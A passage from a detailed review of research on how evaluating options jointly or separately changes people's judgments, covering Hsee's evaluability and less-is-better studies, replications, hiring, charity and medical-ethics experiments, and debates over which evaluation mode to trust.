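| Range given, both seen | $222 | $186 |

Among students who did not know the range, offers were $44 higher for the 20-disc machine when each student saw only one machine, but $24 higher for the better-sounding machine when students saw both. This reversal was significant (t = 3.32, p < .01). Students who knew the range favored the better-sounding machine in both conditions.

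Hsee reports no direct test of whether the range changed the size of the reversal. Such a test matters because two effects can be similar in size even if only one is significant. His figures allow a rough test. Joint evaluation raised the better-sounding machine's relative value by $68 without the range and lowered it by $9 with the range. The difference of $77 is about 2.7 standard errors, so the range probably did change the size of the reversal.

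This experiment is the strongest test of the evaluability hypothesis because Hsee changed only whether students knew the usual range of distortion. The machines, the response scale and the two evaluation modes stayed the same, and students presumably cared just as much about sound. Explanations based on how important an attribute is, how easily options can be compared on it, or what people think they should want give no obvious reason for the reversal to vanish when students learn that range.

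The prices also changed where the hypothesis implies they should. In separate evaluation, knowing the range had much the same effect as seeing a second machine. It reduced the average offer for the 20-disc machine from $256 to $177 among students who saw it alone, but changed neither joint price by more than $18.

Mentioning the range improved the better-sounding machine's position by $89 in separate evaluation but only $12 in joint evaluation. Extra attention to distortion does not easily explain this gap, because it should have helped the machine in both modes. Students also did not need to become experts for the range to have this effect. On the same scale from 1 to 4 that Hsee used in the hiring study, their understanding of distortion rose only from 1.98 to 2.53, still well below their understanding of disc capacity, at about 3.2.

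### When less seems better

A buyer could reasonably prefer either CD changer, but *Less Is Better* (Hsee, 1998) used pairs in which one option was clearly more valuable. People who saw only the lesser option could still place a higher value on it than others placed on the better option when they saw it alone. Hsee called this the less-is-better effect.

In the first study, 83 students imagined that a friend had given them a farewell gift. Some read about a $55 wool coat from a store where coats cost between $50 and $500. Others read about a $45 wool scarf from a store where scarves cost between $5 and $50. Students rated the friend who gave the scarf as more generous, with an average of 5.63 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 5.00 for the coat (t = 3.13, p < .01). Students who read about the scarf also thought their gift was more expensive, although the question stated its price. Hsee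 did not include a joint condition in this study.

Hsee asked 69 students what they would pay for ice cream on a beach in Chicago. One vendor served 8 ounces in a 10-ounce cup, leaving it partly empty, while the other served 7 ounces in a 5-ounce cup, so the ice cream rose above the rim. In a second version with 98 students, Hsee used life-size drawings and left out the measurements. The larger serving now filled its cup exactly, so it no longer looked skimpy, but the smaller one still overflowed.

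Hsee also asked 104 students to price dinnerware in a clearance sale. One set had 24 pieces, all intact. The other had the same 24 pieces plus eight cups, two of them broken, and eight saucers, seven of them broken. It therefore had seven more intact pieces than the smaller set. These are the average offers in the three pricing studies:

| | More valuable option, seen alone | Less valuable option, seen alone | More valuable option, both seen | Less valuable option, both seen |
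|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ice cream with measurements | $1.66 | $2.26 | $1.85 | $1.56 |
| Ice cream in life-size drawings | $1.80 | $2.23 | $2.02 | $1.81 |
| Dinnerware | $23.25 | $32.69 | $32.03 | $29.70 |

All six gaps were statistically significant. Hsee's explanation is that few people know whether 7 ounces is a lot of ice cream, but anyone can see whether a cup is full. He adds that nobody knowingly preferred less, since the people who valued the lesser option more had not seen the better one. He expects the effect to be weaker among people who know the product, such as ice cream sellers, who can judge 7 ounces without relying on how full the cup is.

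Willemsen and Keren (2004), in *The role of negative features in joint and separate evaluation*, offer another explanation, that negative features count for more when people rate options separately than when they rate them jointly. This could explain the results for the broken saucers and the torn dictionary cover. It works less well for the life-size ice cream, where an overflowing cup beat a full one, or for the coat, whose only flaw was being cheap for a coat.

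In *"Less Is Better" in Separate Evaluations Versus "More Is Better" in Joint Evaluations*, Vonasch, Hung and colleagues (2023) repeated the gift study, the first ice cream study and the dinnerware study with 403 participants. The table compares their effect sizes with the original ones. Each effect size is the gap between two averages divided by a standard deviation. The separate columns show the advantage of the less valuable option, and the joint columns show the advantage of the more valuable one.

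| | Separate, original | Separate, replication | Joint, original | Joint, replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gifts | 0.70 | 0.99 | not tested | not tested |
| Ice cream | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.92 | 0.33 |
| Dinnerware | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.37 | 0.09 |

The less-is-better effect appeared in all three studies, though for ice cream it was less than half its original size. Many Labs 2, a project that repeated well-known psychology experiments in many countries, also found the effect for the gifts. *Ok Google*, a paper on running experiments through virtual assistants, reports that the effect was significant in both the American and the international samples.

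The replication gave weaker support to the predictions about joint evaluation. People who saw both servings still offered more for the larger one, but the effect was about a third of its original size. For dinnerware, the 95% confidence interval for the effect ran from −0.05 to 0.23, so the replication provides no clear evidence that people who see both sets prefer the larger one.

In a 2025 SIPS conference talk, *Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition*, one of the replicators asked what to conclude when the surprising half of a result replicates but the obvious half does not, and suggested that the supposed mechanism may be wrong. The dinnerware result best supports this view. Anyone who reads both lists can see that the larger set contains everything in the smaller one, so if comparison reveals value, people should clearly value the larger set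 more.

But people may not think the set with broken pieces is better. A buyer has to throw away nine pieces and may wonder how carefully the shop has handled the rest. Even Hsee's students offered only $2.33 more for that set when they saw both. Buyers have no similar reason to dislike a larger serving of ice cream, and the joint preference for it did replicate. The weaker joint results therefore cast more doubt on the idea that comparison restores the correct ranking than on the idea that it changes relative value. For dinnerware, as for the programmers, comparison removed one option's lead without giving the other a clear lead.

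Neither Vonasch and colleagues nor Wong and Feldman repeated the CD changer study. Replicating it would reveal more about the mechanism than either of their replications.

### Choosing and pricing gambles

The difference between joint and separate evaluation may also contribute to the older preference reversal, in which people choose a safe gamble over a risky one but set a higher price on the risky one. People see both gambles when they choose but usually see only one when they set a price. If a chance of winning is harder to judge alone than the size of a prize, pricing the gambles separately should favor the one with the larger prize. Letting people compare the gambles while they price them should then make reversals less common.

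Schmeltzer, Caverni and Warglien compared separate and joint evaluation of gambles in *How does preference reversal appear and disappear* (2004). Participants favored the riskier gambles when they considered them separately and the safer ones when they considered them in pairs. This held both when they chose a gamble to play and when they set a minimum selling price. The classic reversal between choices and prices therefore disappeared when the evaluation mode stayed the same.

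López-Pérez and Spiegelman (2024) got a different result in *Easier comparison of bets in evaluation does not reduce classical preference reversals*. They gave 325 participants in Madrid and Montpellier three pairs of gambles, with real money at stake. In one pair, the safe gamble offered a 29 in 30 chance of winning €8, and the risky one offered a 10 in 30 chance of winning €24. Participants chose between the gambles in each pair and also priced each gamble on its own.

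The researchers varied how easily participants could recall the other gamble. One group did the three tasks for each pair one right after another. A second group did mental arithmetic between the first task and the second. A third group followed the same procedure as the first but also drew each gamble and wrote down their choices and prices. A fourth, smaller group did the tasks for all three pairs in random order. If people reverse their preferences because they forget the other gamble, the group with written records should have reversed least.

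Instead, that group chose the safe gamble but priced the risky one higher in 19.4% of pairs, a statistically significant increase over the first group's 13.9%. The rates in the second and fourth groups were 16.1% and 22.9%, and neither differed significantly from the first group's.

A written record differs from joint evaluation because people may not look at it, and anyone who priced a gamble before seeing its partner had nothing to look up, whereas Schmeltzer, Caverni and Warglien's participants considered both gambles together. This difference may explain some of the disagreement, but probably not all of it. López-Pérez and Spiegelman also describe an eye-tracking experiment in which a second gamble was present during pricing. People who paid more attention to it put a lower price on the risky gamble, as expected, but the effect was too small to measurably change the reversal rate.

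A lack of comparison is probably not the main cause of the classic reversal, but the 2004 result is hard to explain unless comparison plays some part. The dispute has little bearing on the hiring and CD changer studies because they kept the response scale constant.

### Cause and frequency

Experiments like these can show that the evaluation mode causes a change in relative value. In the hiring study, students were randomly assigned to see one candidate or both, and all of them answered the same question about salary. The groups therefore differed systematically only in what they could compare.

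The experiments cannot show how often rankings reverse among ordinary options, because the researchers chose the options to produce reversals. Hsee deliberately paired options so that one was better on an attribute that is hard to judge and the other was better on an attribute that is easy to judge. He also notes that a reversal is possible only if people prefer the option that is better on the hard attribute when they evaluate the two jointly. Many real pairs must not meet these conditions, either because one option is better in every way that people can judge or because buyers already know what all the numbers mean. To estimate how common reversals are, a researcher would have to sample pairs from a real shop or pile of job applications and test each pair in both modes.

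Such a count would still not include changes in preference that don't affect the ranking. Hsee and Leclerc reported in 1998 that low-quality products seemed more desirable in joint evaluation than in separate evaluation, and high-quality products less desirable, but the ranking did not reverse.

Average prices also don't show how many people would change their minds. In pure separate evaluation, each person prices only one option, so a $5,900 gap between two groups could come from a small change of opinion in most people or a large one in a few. López-Pérez and Spiegelman could count individual reversals because each participant priced both gambles. Two-thirds of their participants never made the classic reversal, while 14 of the 325 made it on all three pairs and accounted for a quarter of all such reversals.

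## Studies of trading, hiring, giving and medical ethics

Most participants in the laboratory studies priced things they would never buy. People might judge more consistently when they spend their own money, know the goods, or decide something that matters, such as whom to hire or which charity to fund. Some studies of such decisions have a clear standard for which option is better, so they can show whether comparing options improved people's judgments or only changed them.

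### Bids for sports cards

In *Preference Reversals of a Different Kind*, List (2002) looked for the less-is-better effect at a sports-card trading show, where people bid real money. One bundle contained 10 valuable cards, and the other the same 10 plus three cheaper ones. According to Sunstein, quoted in Conversable Economist, people valued the smaller bundle more when the bundles were shown separately and the larger one more when they saw both together.

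Buyers corrected a mistake when they compared the bundles side by side. A buyer who doesn't want the three extra cards can throw them away, so the larger bundle is worth at least as much as the smaller one, unless the cheap cards make the buyer doubt the condition of the rest.

Professional card dealers also reversed their preferences, though less sharply than ordinary collectors. Hsee had expected the effect to be weaker among people who know the product. Dealers know what cards sell for, so ignorance of prices is unlikely to be the whole explanation. They may have judged a bundle partly by the average quality of its cards, and the three cheap cards lowered that average.

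Economists face a similar problem when they use surveys to value things that have no market price, such as a protected wetland. Alevy, List and Adamowicz (2010) point out in *How Can Behavioral Economics Inform Non-Market Valuation?* that one common survey method presents such goods together and another presents each in isolation. The values people state depend heavily on the method. Unlike the card bundles, a wetland has no independently known value to check these answers against.

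### Choosing workers

In *When Performance Trumps Gender Bias* (2015), Bohnet, van Geen and Bazerman tested whether comparing candidates makes employers rely less on stereotypes. In a Harvard laboratory, 180 students did two rounds of a task, either finding words in a grid of letters or adding two-digit numbers. Their first-round scores predicted their second-round scores well, but their sex did not.

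Other students then acted as employers. Each saw one worker or two, with their sex and first-round scores, and chose whose second-round score would determine the employer's pay, at $1 per correct answer. Employers could also take a worker at random from the pool, and all of them knew that the average first-round score was 10. When they saw two workers, one was a man and the other a woman, and one had scored 10 and the other 9. The reversal appeared in the arithmetic task, where the stereotype favors men:

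| | Chose the woman who scored 10 | Chose the man who scored 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Employers who saw one worker | 44% | 65% |
| Employers who saw both | 57% | 3% |

The other 40% of employers who saw both workers took a random worker. These employers had three options instead of two, so if everyone had chosen at random, a given worker's share would have fallen from 50% to 33%. The man's share fell much further than that, while the woman's rose.

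Across both tasks, when employers saw only a worker from the group the stereotype favors, 66% chose that worker. When they saw two workers, 32% chose the one from the favored group and 31% chose the one from the other group. Seeing two workers instead of one also reduced the share of employers who chose a below-average scorer from about 51%, which is what random choice would produce, to 8%.

The evidence that comparison increased reliance on past performance is stronger than the evidence that it reduced reliance on stereotypes. Each change was significant in its own analysis, but when Bohnet and colleagues tested both together, only the increased reliance on performance remained significant. In the word task, which stereotypically favors women, past performance mattered in both joint and separate evaluation.

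Comparison improved decisions as the study measured them, by the employer's earnings. The money was real, but choosing a worker who scored 9 would probably cost the employer at most about a dollar compared with choosing a random worker. The experiment therefore doesn't show how employers would behave if a bad choice were expensive.

A smaller experiment tested whether employers disliked hiring women for arithmetic or men for word puzzles. Each employer saw one worker and learned that worker's second-round score, which would determine the employer's pay, so there was nothing to predict. In the arithmetic task, 41% of employers shown a woman chose her and 35% of those shown a man chose him. In the word task the shares were almost equal. The bias in the main experiment therefore probably came from beliefs about future performance.

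Bohnet and colleagues suggest that comparison makes employers reason more carefully, or that it gives them more evidence about the stereotype. In their model of the second explanation, an employer predicts a worker's next score as

Predicted score = α × first score + (1 − α) × believed average for the worker's sex

where α is between 0 and 1. Suppose an employer believes that men average more than 10 and women less. A woman who scored 10 then seems a slightly worse bet than a random worker. A man who scored 9 is evidence against the stereotype. If that evidence is strong enough, the employer will conclude that women do better than average and choose her.

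This model cannot explain the whole result. The woman's score of exactly 10 can weaken the employer's belief but not reverse it, so the man's 9 must reverse it. An employer whose belief is reversed by that 9 should also reject the man when he is the only candidate, because both his score and his sex would count against him. Yet 65% of employers who saw him alone chose him. If the groups of employers were alike, at least a fifth of them would have chosen both the man alone and the woman in the pair, which is impossible under the model.

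The evaluability hypothesis explains the result only a little better. Every employer already knew the average score, which should have helped them see that a score of 9 was below average, though they may not have known whether a one-point difference mattered.

Employers in the experiment also never compared two workers with equal scores. A higher score gives an employer an easy reason to choose one candidate over the other. When scores are equal, stereotypes might still determine the choice in joint evaluation.

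### Promotion decisions at universities

Real hiring committees weigh many attributes at once and may discuss candidates for hours. The closest test in such a setting is *Evaluating multiple candidates simultaneously reduces racial disparities in promotion and tenure* (2026), which analyzes 1,804 decisions at six American universities. Committees evaluated 906 candidates jointly and 898 separately.

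Black and Hispanic candidates received 9% fewer negative votes from their departments in joint evaluation. The comparison controls for research productivity, grants, rank, gender, discipline, school and department size. The researchers calculate that this difference raised these candidates' likelihood of promotion by 16.2%, a figure that depends on their model of how department votes affect later decisions.

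The study is valuable evidence despite its weaker design because these decisions had serious consequences for the candidates. The researchers did not assign the evaluation mode, so departments that evaluated several candidates together may have differed from the others in ways the controls miss. Committees also read the candidates' work, and a measure of productivity can capture only part of its quality. The result agrees with the laboratory finding that comparison reduces the influence of group membership, but the study didn't test gender stereotypes.

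Few people who make such decisions would have predicted this result. Of 289 professors who had served on promotion committees, 17% expected joint evaluation to help candidates from underrepresented minorities, and 43% expected separate evaluation to help them.

### Overhead costs and lives saved

Donors often prefer charities that spend little on administration, although a charity with high overhead can do more good per dollar. In *The evaluability bias in charitable giving*, Caviola, Faulmüller and colleagues (2014) asked 94 Americans how much they would hypothetically give to one or both of two imaginary charities. The first spent $600 of every $1,000 on administration and saved five lives with the rest. The second had lower overhead but saved fewer than half as many.

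Participants who saw only one charity offered an average of $254 if it had low overhead and $156 if it saved more lives. Participants who saw both offered an average of $102 to the charity with low overhead and $310 to the one that saved more lives. Both differences were significant.

Donors who want to save as many lives as possible would do best to choose the charity that saves the most lives per $1,000 donated. That figure already accounts for administrative costs, so penalizing a charity for its overhead as well counts the same cost twice.

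A second experiment, with 201 participants, tested whether overhead would still matter once people could compare lives saved. Three charities each saved five lives per $1,000 but had different overheads. Participants saw one of them alone, or beside a charity that saved two lives and had 5% overhead. The average offers were:

| Overhead of the charity saving five lives | Offer when seen alone | Offer when both seen | Offer to the charity saving two lives when both seen |
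|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $284 | $358 | $60 |
| 30% | $192 | $294 | $143 |
| 90% | $117 | $241 | $161 |

The first row provides the cleanest test, because the two charities had the same overhead and one saved more lives. Participants who saw only the less effective charity offered it $316, and those who saw only the better one offered $284, a difference well within the range of chance. People who saw one charity seem to have had little idea whether two or five lives was a good result. Those who saw both strongly favored the charity that saved more.

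Overhead still mattered in joint evaluation. The more effective charity's lead fell from $298 to $80 as its overhead rose from 5% to 90%, and the $80 lead was not quite significant (p = .064). Caviola and colleagues conclude that people value low overhead for its own sake, though less than they value saving lives. Some participants may also have doubted that a charity spending 90% of its income on administration could save five lives.

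Participants who saw one charity could offer it up to $500, while those who saw both had a combined limit of $500. Each dollar offered to one charity therefore left less for the other, which probably widened the gaps in joint evaluation. The published test figures also suggest that the researchers analyzed each donor's two gifts as if they came from different people. Under a shared limit, this tends to overstate how certain a gap is. The $208 gap in the first experiment is large enough to pass a stricter test, but the evidence for the $80 gap is weaker than its p-value suggests.

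### Donations to causes in greater need

*The Closing-the-Gap Effect* examined fundraising progress instead of lives saved. Researchers told 300 people in Britain about one or both of two real food charities, each trying to raise £3,000. One had raised £2,930 and the other £300. The researchers varied which charity was closer to its goal, so that a general preference for one of them would not affect the result. Participants entered a lottery for £100 and said how much of it they would give, so a winner's answer had real consequences.

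People who saw one charity gave an average of £56 if it was far from its goal and £51 if it was close. People who saw both divided £100 between them, giving an average of £65 to the charity far from its goal and £35 to the other. Seeing both charities therefore strengthened the preference but did not reverse it. Because the total was fixed, moving about £15 from one charity to the other was enough to turn an equal split into a gap of about £30. Part of the difference between joint and separate evaluation therefore comes from asking people to divide a fixed sum.

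In another experiment, every participant received a real bonus to keep or donate, and donors again preferred the cause furthest from its goal. This preference was weaker when the causes had made similar progress, and it disappeared when the recipients were for-profit businesses. The researchers also found the pattern in records of more than 10,000 projects on Kiva, a website where people lend their own money without interest. That suggests the preference extends beyond experiments, though projects far from their goals may attract lenders for other reasons.

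Comparing projects directed donors' attention to need, but need isn't always the right standard. If a project receives its money only when it reaches its goal, the last £70 may do more good than £70 toward a target that is still £2,700 away. Donors seem to have considered this, because the effect was weaker when rewards depended on reaching the goal.

A study of fundraising events shows how a reversal can occur without a mistake in either joint or separate evaluation. *The Martyrdom Effect* reports an experiment in which people who considered only a charity picnic offered to donate $16.59 on average, while people who considered only a five-mile charity run offered $26.33. Among people who saw both events, 68% preferred the picnic. But the first two groups named an amount, while the third chose an event to attend. Someone could sensibly offer more money for a run that seems meaningful and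 still prefer to attend a picnic. The experiment has no standard for which event people should prefer.

### Lives saved and the identity of the patients

Erlandsson (2021) used separate evaluation, joint evaluation and forced choice to test seven helping effects, such as the tendency to favor people from a particular group. Participants had to allocate limited help among groups of people in urgent need.

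*Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments* (2025) reports that when participants rated programs one at a time, they gave similar ratings to programs for different groups, however many people each program helped. When they rated programs side by side, the number of lives saved had a large effect on their ratings, and the patients' identity had a much smaller one.

In a related study by Erlandsson and colleagues, participants adjusted two medical programs until they seemed equally attractive and then had to choose one. They tended to choose the program that helped the group they preferred, such as children. They may have been breaking a tie, which would not contradict their earlier answers. Even so, the result suggests that group identity can affect a direct comparison when the number of lives saved doesn't settle the choice.

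Saving more lives is a widely accepted standard, but not the only one. A person who gives priority to children may be following a moral principle, so the shift toward saving more lives is not a correction in the same sense as the higher bids for the larger card bundle.

### The ethics of medical treatments

The 2025 study deliberately used two considerations that both matter morally. Participants rated how ethical it was to fund hypothetical programs for patients with an imaginary cancer. In each of nine pairs, one program saved a larger share of patients, while the other spared patients a painful or unpleasant symptom.

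In the experiment on evaluation mode, some participants saw both programs in a pair on one page, and others saw one program per page. Participants who saw pairs rated the more effective program about half a standard deviation higher on average (d = 0.49), while those who saw one program at a time rated the two kinds almost equally (d = 0.02). The difference between modes was statistically significant (p = .002). For the pair involving eczema, the average ratings were 6.73 and 5.27 in joint evaluation but 5.88 and 5.86 in separate evaluation.

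This was a shift from indifference to a preference, not a reversal. The researchers had predicted that people who saw programs one at a time would favor relieving the symptom, but these participants did not. They saw all 18 programs in turn, which is a weaker test than pure separate evaluation. It made no significant difference whether the suffering came from the disease or was a side effect of the treatment.

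The sample is a weakness because only 126 of 249 participants passed a comprehension check that asked them to recognize a program that was better in every way. This left 49 people in joint evaluation and 77 in the other condition, so the check removed more people from joint evaluation if the original groups were similar in size. The results were essentially the same with everyone included, so the exclusions are unlikely to have created the effect.

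The study's other experiments showed participants both programs together and varied the response scale. Participants favored the more effective program in 57% of choices and 62% of ratings, excluding ties, and the difference was not significant. A repeat with students also found little difference. When participants filled in the survival rate that would make two programs equally ethical, their answers favored effectiveness in 85% of cases. The switch from choices to ratings may therefore have distorted earlier comparisons of joint choices with separate ratings less than their designs suggest, at least for judgments like these, but other response formats can change the result considerably.

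The study shows that people give survival more weight when they compare the treatments. It does not show that these judgments are better, because no fact about the treatments determines how much suffering an extra chance of survival is worth.

### Visible differences and ties

Comparison improved judgments most clearly for the card bundles, the workers and the charities that saved different numbers of lives. In all three cases, the options differed on the relevant attribute and the researchers showed it accurately, so people only had to notice which bundle contained more cards, which worker had scored higher or which charity saved more lives.

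Comparison can have a different effect when the options are equal on the attribute that matters. Caviola and colleagues cite a study by Baron and Szymanska in which people saw two charities that did equal good per dollar and gave more to the one with lower overhead. That preference did no harm, but it would if the charity with higher overhead were more effective and donors had no way to know. Similarly, a polished answer can win when the judge cannot detect its error.

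## Arguments about which judgment to trust

A joint-separate reversal, such as the one in the dictionary study, shows that people's judgments do not follow one fixed ranking, but it does not show which judgment, if either, is mistaken. To call one a mistake, a researcher needs a standard other than the two judgments.

*Distinction Bias* (Hsee and Zhang, 2004) distinguishes two kinds of inconsistency. An inconsistency is internal when something irrelevant changes a person's preferences, which shows only that the preferences are unstable. It is substantive when people fail to choose what is best for them. Hsee and Zhang class the earlier reversals as internal. The dictionary study is a clear example, because nobody went on to use either dictionary.

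### The case for comparison

The simplest argument for trusting joint evaluation is that it provides more information. A judge who sees two options has all the information about each that a judge who sees only one would have, and could ignore the second option if it didn't help. An ideal reasoner would therefore never expect to do worse by looking at both.

Comparison also lets people use attributes that are hard to judge in isolation, which matters most when the easy ones are misleading. *Evaluating multiple candidates simultaneously reduces racial disparities in promotion and tenure* gives the example of an evaluator who has no other leadership records to compare a woman's with, and so may rely on stereotypes about women as leaders.

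Some behavioral scientists recommend joint evaluation for choosing between public policies. According to *If you rise, I fall* (2022), people who consider one policy often focus on whether their own group or another group receives more, while people who compare policies focus more on whether each one leaves their own group better or worse off. Joint evaluation improves these choices only if a group's own gains are a better standard than its position relative to others, and people can reasonably disagree about that.

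### Predicted and actual happiness

The main argument against joint evaluation is that people usually compare options when they choose, but then live with only one. Hsee and Zhang imagine an interesting job that pays $60,000 a year and a tedious one that pays $70,000. The $10,000 difference looks large when the offers are side by side. Someone who takes the tedious job may rarely think about the other salary but will notice the tedium every day. Distinction bias is the tendency in joint evaluation to overestimate how much a difference between options will matter to someone who experiences only one of them.

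Hsee and Zhang expect this mistake when options differ in quantity but not when they differ in kind. Two good salaries feel much the same when each is seen alone, as do two above-average test scores when only the average is known. But a gain and a loss feel different even without a comparison.

To test this, Hsee and Zhang asked 249 students to imagine selling a book of their own poems on campus. One group compared four sales figures and rated how happy they would be with each, from 1 to 9. Four other groups each rated a single figure. The average ratings were:

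| | No buyers | 80 buyers | 160 buyers | 240 buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students who saw all four figures | 1.66 | 3.34 | 6.26 | 8.54 |
| Students who saw one figure | 2.18 | 7.14 | 7.57 | 7.86 |

Students who saw all four figures rated 240 buyers 5.2 points above 80 buyers. Among students who saw only one figure, the gap was 0.7 points, which could be due to chance. Comparison reduced the rated gap between no buyers and 80 buyers, which is a difference in kind, from 5.0 points to 1.7.

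This experiment alone doesn't show that comparison misleads people, because neither group had sold any books. Students who rated all four figures on one scale may also have given 80 buyers a low number to leave room for the higher figures.

A second experiment, with 360 students, included real experiences. Some students compared four tasks and predicted how they would feel after each: reading 10 or 25 negative words, such as "hatred", or 10 or 25 positive ones, such as "love". Others did one task and rated their feelings afterward. The students who compared the tasks expected the longer list of each kind to affect their feelings about 0.7 points more than the shorter one, but length made no significant difference to the ratings of those who read a list. The predictions were more accurate about the difference between positive and negative words. Students expected ratings to be 2.0 points higher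 after ten positive words than after ten negative ones, and the actual difference was 2.1 points.

The third experiment tested whether such mispredictions lead to bad choices. It involved 243 students at a university in eastern China. The two options were to write about a personal failure while eating a 15-gram chocolate or to write about a success while eating a 5-gram chocolate. Of the students who chose for themselves, 65% took the failure and the larger chocolate. The share was also 65% among students who chose for another student, although the researchers had told them to maximize that student's happiness and had explained that the student wouldn't know about the alternative.

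Students who received one option without choosing it were much happier with the success and the smaller chocolate. Their average rating was 2.41 on a scale from −4 to 4, compared with −0.71 for the failure and the larger chocolate. The students who chose for someone else had also predicted how the other student would feel about each task and each chocolate:

| | Predicted happiness | Reported happiness |
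|---|---|---|
| Writing about a success | 2.13 | 2.29 |
| Writing about a failure | −0.58 | −2.23 |
| 5-gram chocolate | 0.47 | 1.94 |
| 15-gram chocolate | 2.67 | 1.65 |

These students expected the larger chocolate to bring 2.2 points more happiness than the smaller one, but it brought no more. They also underestimated how unpleasant it would be to write about a failure. Yet the sum of their predictions for task and chocolate slightly favors the option most of them rejected, by 2.60 to 2.09, so overestimating the effect of the chocolate is probably not the whole explanation. To check whether people had chosen on grounds other than happiness, Hsee and Zhang asked 33 more students which option would make others happier. About two-thirds named the one with the larger chocolate, so most choosers probably did expect to be happier with it.

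Anvari, Olsen and colleagues (2021), in *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes*, repeated the first two experiments with 824 people recruited online. They replicated the poetry result, in which people who compared the sales figures overestimated the effect of differences in quantity, but not of the difference in kind between no buyers and 80 buyers. They did not replicate the word result, because people who compared the tasks did not consistently overestimate the effect of a longer list. Participants in the replication copied and pasted words instead of reading them, which may have changed the experience.

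The replication thus supports the experiment about imagined feelings but not the one designed to test predictions against real feelings. Hsee and Zhang found the same pattern with noises and pictures as in the chocolate experiment. But the *Distinction Bias* entry in FORRT's online atlas of replications lists no other replication of their paper, so the best evidence that comparison leads to worse choices still comes from the original researchers.

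Hsee and Zhang check predictions made in joint evaluation against the happiness that people report in separate evaluation, but those reports are judgments too, so they are also open to question. A student might enjoy 15 grams of chocolate more than he would enjoy 5 grams and still circle the same number, because he has no other amount to compare it with. The ratings would then understate a real difference in pleasure. Behavior, such as whether buyers return a product, would be a more independent test.

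### Differences that look important

Comparison can also draw attention to a difference that has no effect on experience. In joint evaluation, Hsee's students offered more for the CD changer with less distortion, but Conversable Economist points out that most people have no idea whether they would hear the difference. Learning the usual range of distortion ratings made the reversal disappear, but it wouldn't help people know whether they could hear the difference.

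The economics blog Marginal Revolution similarly suggests that the dictionary with 20,000 entries may be worse for most purposes, because it is less portable and takes longer to search. Comparing the dictionaries shows a buyer which one has more entries, but not how much the extra entries are worth.

Sunstein concludes that neither joint nor separate evaluation is reliable in general, and that the right one depends on the goal, such as benefiting consumers, preventing discrimination or deterring wrongdoing. In some circumstances he would prefer what he calls global evaluation, which covers a much wider set of options, but he accepts that it is often not feasible.

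Sellers can exploit either mode. In passages that Conversable Economist quotes, Sunstein explains that a seller whose customers will see only one product should show them a good feature they can judge, such as an intact cover. The seller can state a weak feature in terms they can't judge, such as a distortion rating. If customers will compare products, the seller should make it easy to compare them on a feature that seems important, whether or not it is. A Marginal Revolution post gives the hypothetical example of a computer maker who advertises a screen with 1.073 billion colors against a rival's 16.7 million, and draws less attention to a battery that lasts six hours instead of eight. The post's writer would still rather see both products and decide what matters, but admits that this preference may be a bias.

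### Options as information

Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie argued in 2014 that joint-separate reversals may not be reversals of preference. People who see different options learn different things about what is normal, so they can give different answers while wanting the same things.

*Constructed Preferences, Rationality, and Choice Architecture* (McKenzie, Sher and colleagues, 2018) describes the experiment behind this argument, a version of Hsee's hiring problem with a fictitious programming language called YT. One candidate had a grade average of 3.8 and had written 10 YT programs, while the other had a 3.1 and had written 70. Undergraduates saw one or both candidates and proposed salaries, and the usual reversal appeared. They also estimated what low, average and high YT experience would be among all the applicants.

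These estimates differed greatly between the groups and were close to the numbers the students had seen. Suppose a student who sees only the candidate with 10 programs guesses that the average is about 10, while a student who sees only the candidate with 70 guesses about 70. Each candidate's experience then seems ordinary, so each student bases the salary on grades. A student who sees both candidates might guess an average of 40, which makes one seem inexperienced and the other experienced.

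Sher and McKenzie then gave each student's estimates to a new participant as background information. Each new participant evaluated only one candidate, but the salaries they assigned still showed the reversal. The more experienced candidate received a higher salary when the estimates came from students who had seen both candidates, and the one with better grades received a higher salary when each candidate's estimates came from students who had seen only that candidate.

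The experiment shows that beliefs about what is typical are enough to produce a reversal, but it does not show that they are the only cause when people compare the options themselves. The new participants may have given written estimates more weight than the original students gave their own guesses. The result also fits the evaluability hypothesis, since both accounts imply that a second option helps people interpret an unfamiliar number. The two accounts differ mainly on whether the resulting change in judgment is irrational.

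McKenzie and colleagues use a drawing of two tables to explain why an apparent mistake can be a sign of good reasoning. The tabletops are the same size on the page, but most people see them as different because they use depth cues, which are usually helpful. A man who regained his sight after forty years of blindness sees the tops as equal because he has trouble interpreting images in three dimensions.

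In *Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value*, Howes, Warren and colleagues (2016) reach a similar conclusion about cases in which a third option changes people's preference between the first two. They show that if people can calculate value only imprecisely, comparing options feature by feature gives them useful extra evidence, even if it is also imprecise. A person who makes the best use of both kinds of evidence will sometimes reverse a preference when a new option appears.

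### When inconsistency proves a mistake

Inconsistent judgments prove a mistake only if the person has the same information each time. But seeing a second candidate can change what a judge believes about the first, and the way a speaker frames a choice may also convey information.

The other assumption is that the person has a complete ranking, meaning that for any two options, they either prefer one or value both equally. Some economists and philosophers deny that rationality requires this. A student may be unable to rank a large torn dictionary against a small tidy one, yet not value them equally. If the two were equal in value, taking a dollar off the price of one would settle the choice, and for many people it wouldn't. McKenzie and colleagues similarly argue that people don't need to have a value in mind for every object before they are asked. If a person has no ranking, two different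 answers may both be acceptable. But a missing ranking doesn't explain why so many people's answers change in the same direction.

Both assumptions are doubtful in the dictionary study. Students who saw one dictionary could reasonably take its number of entries as typical, and neither dictionary was better in every way. The students' conclusions may still have been wrong, even if their reasoning was sound. Two dictionaries that a researcher picked to differ are poor evidence of what music dictionaries usually contain, so the students who saw both may also have formed a false idea of what is normal.

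The lower price buyers offered for the larger dinnerware set is harder to justify. That set contained everything in the smaller one plus seven more intact pieces, so a buyer who could throw away the broken pieces had no difficult trade-off to make. Buyers could also count the usable pieces without seeing another set. A comparison might change their idea of the market price, but not how many guests the set could serve. Buyers may have suspected careless handling, but that suspicion would have had to be strong to outweigh the extra pieces and lower the average offer by more than $9.

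Not knowing what is typical is an even weaker excuse for the sports-card dealers, who knew the market, or for the employers in Bohnet and colleagues' study, who knew the average score.

### Choosing how to evaluate

Many choices have no independent correct answer, so the best evaluation mode depends on the purpose of the judgment. If the purpose is a good experience, Hsee and Zhang advise people to choose an item in the mode they will use it in. They describe a man who compared two pairs of loudspeakers in a soundproof room and bought the ugly pair because it sounded slightly better. At home the speakers' appearance annoyed him so much that he moved them to the basement. They suggest that such a buyer listen to each pair in a different room, write down an impression, and have a cup of tea in between.

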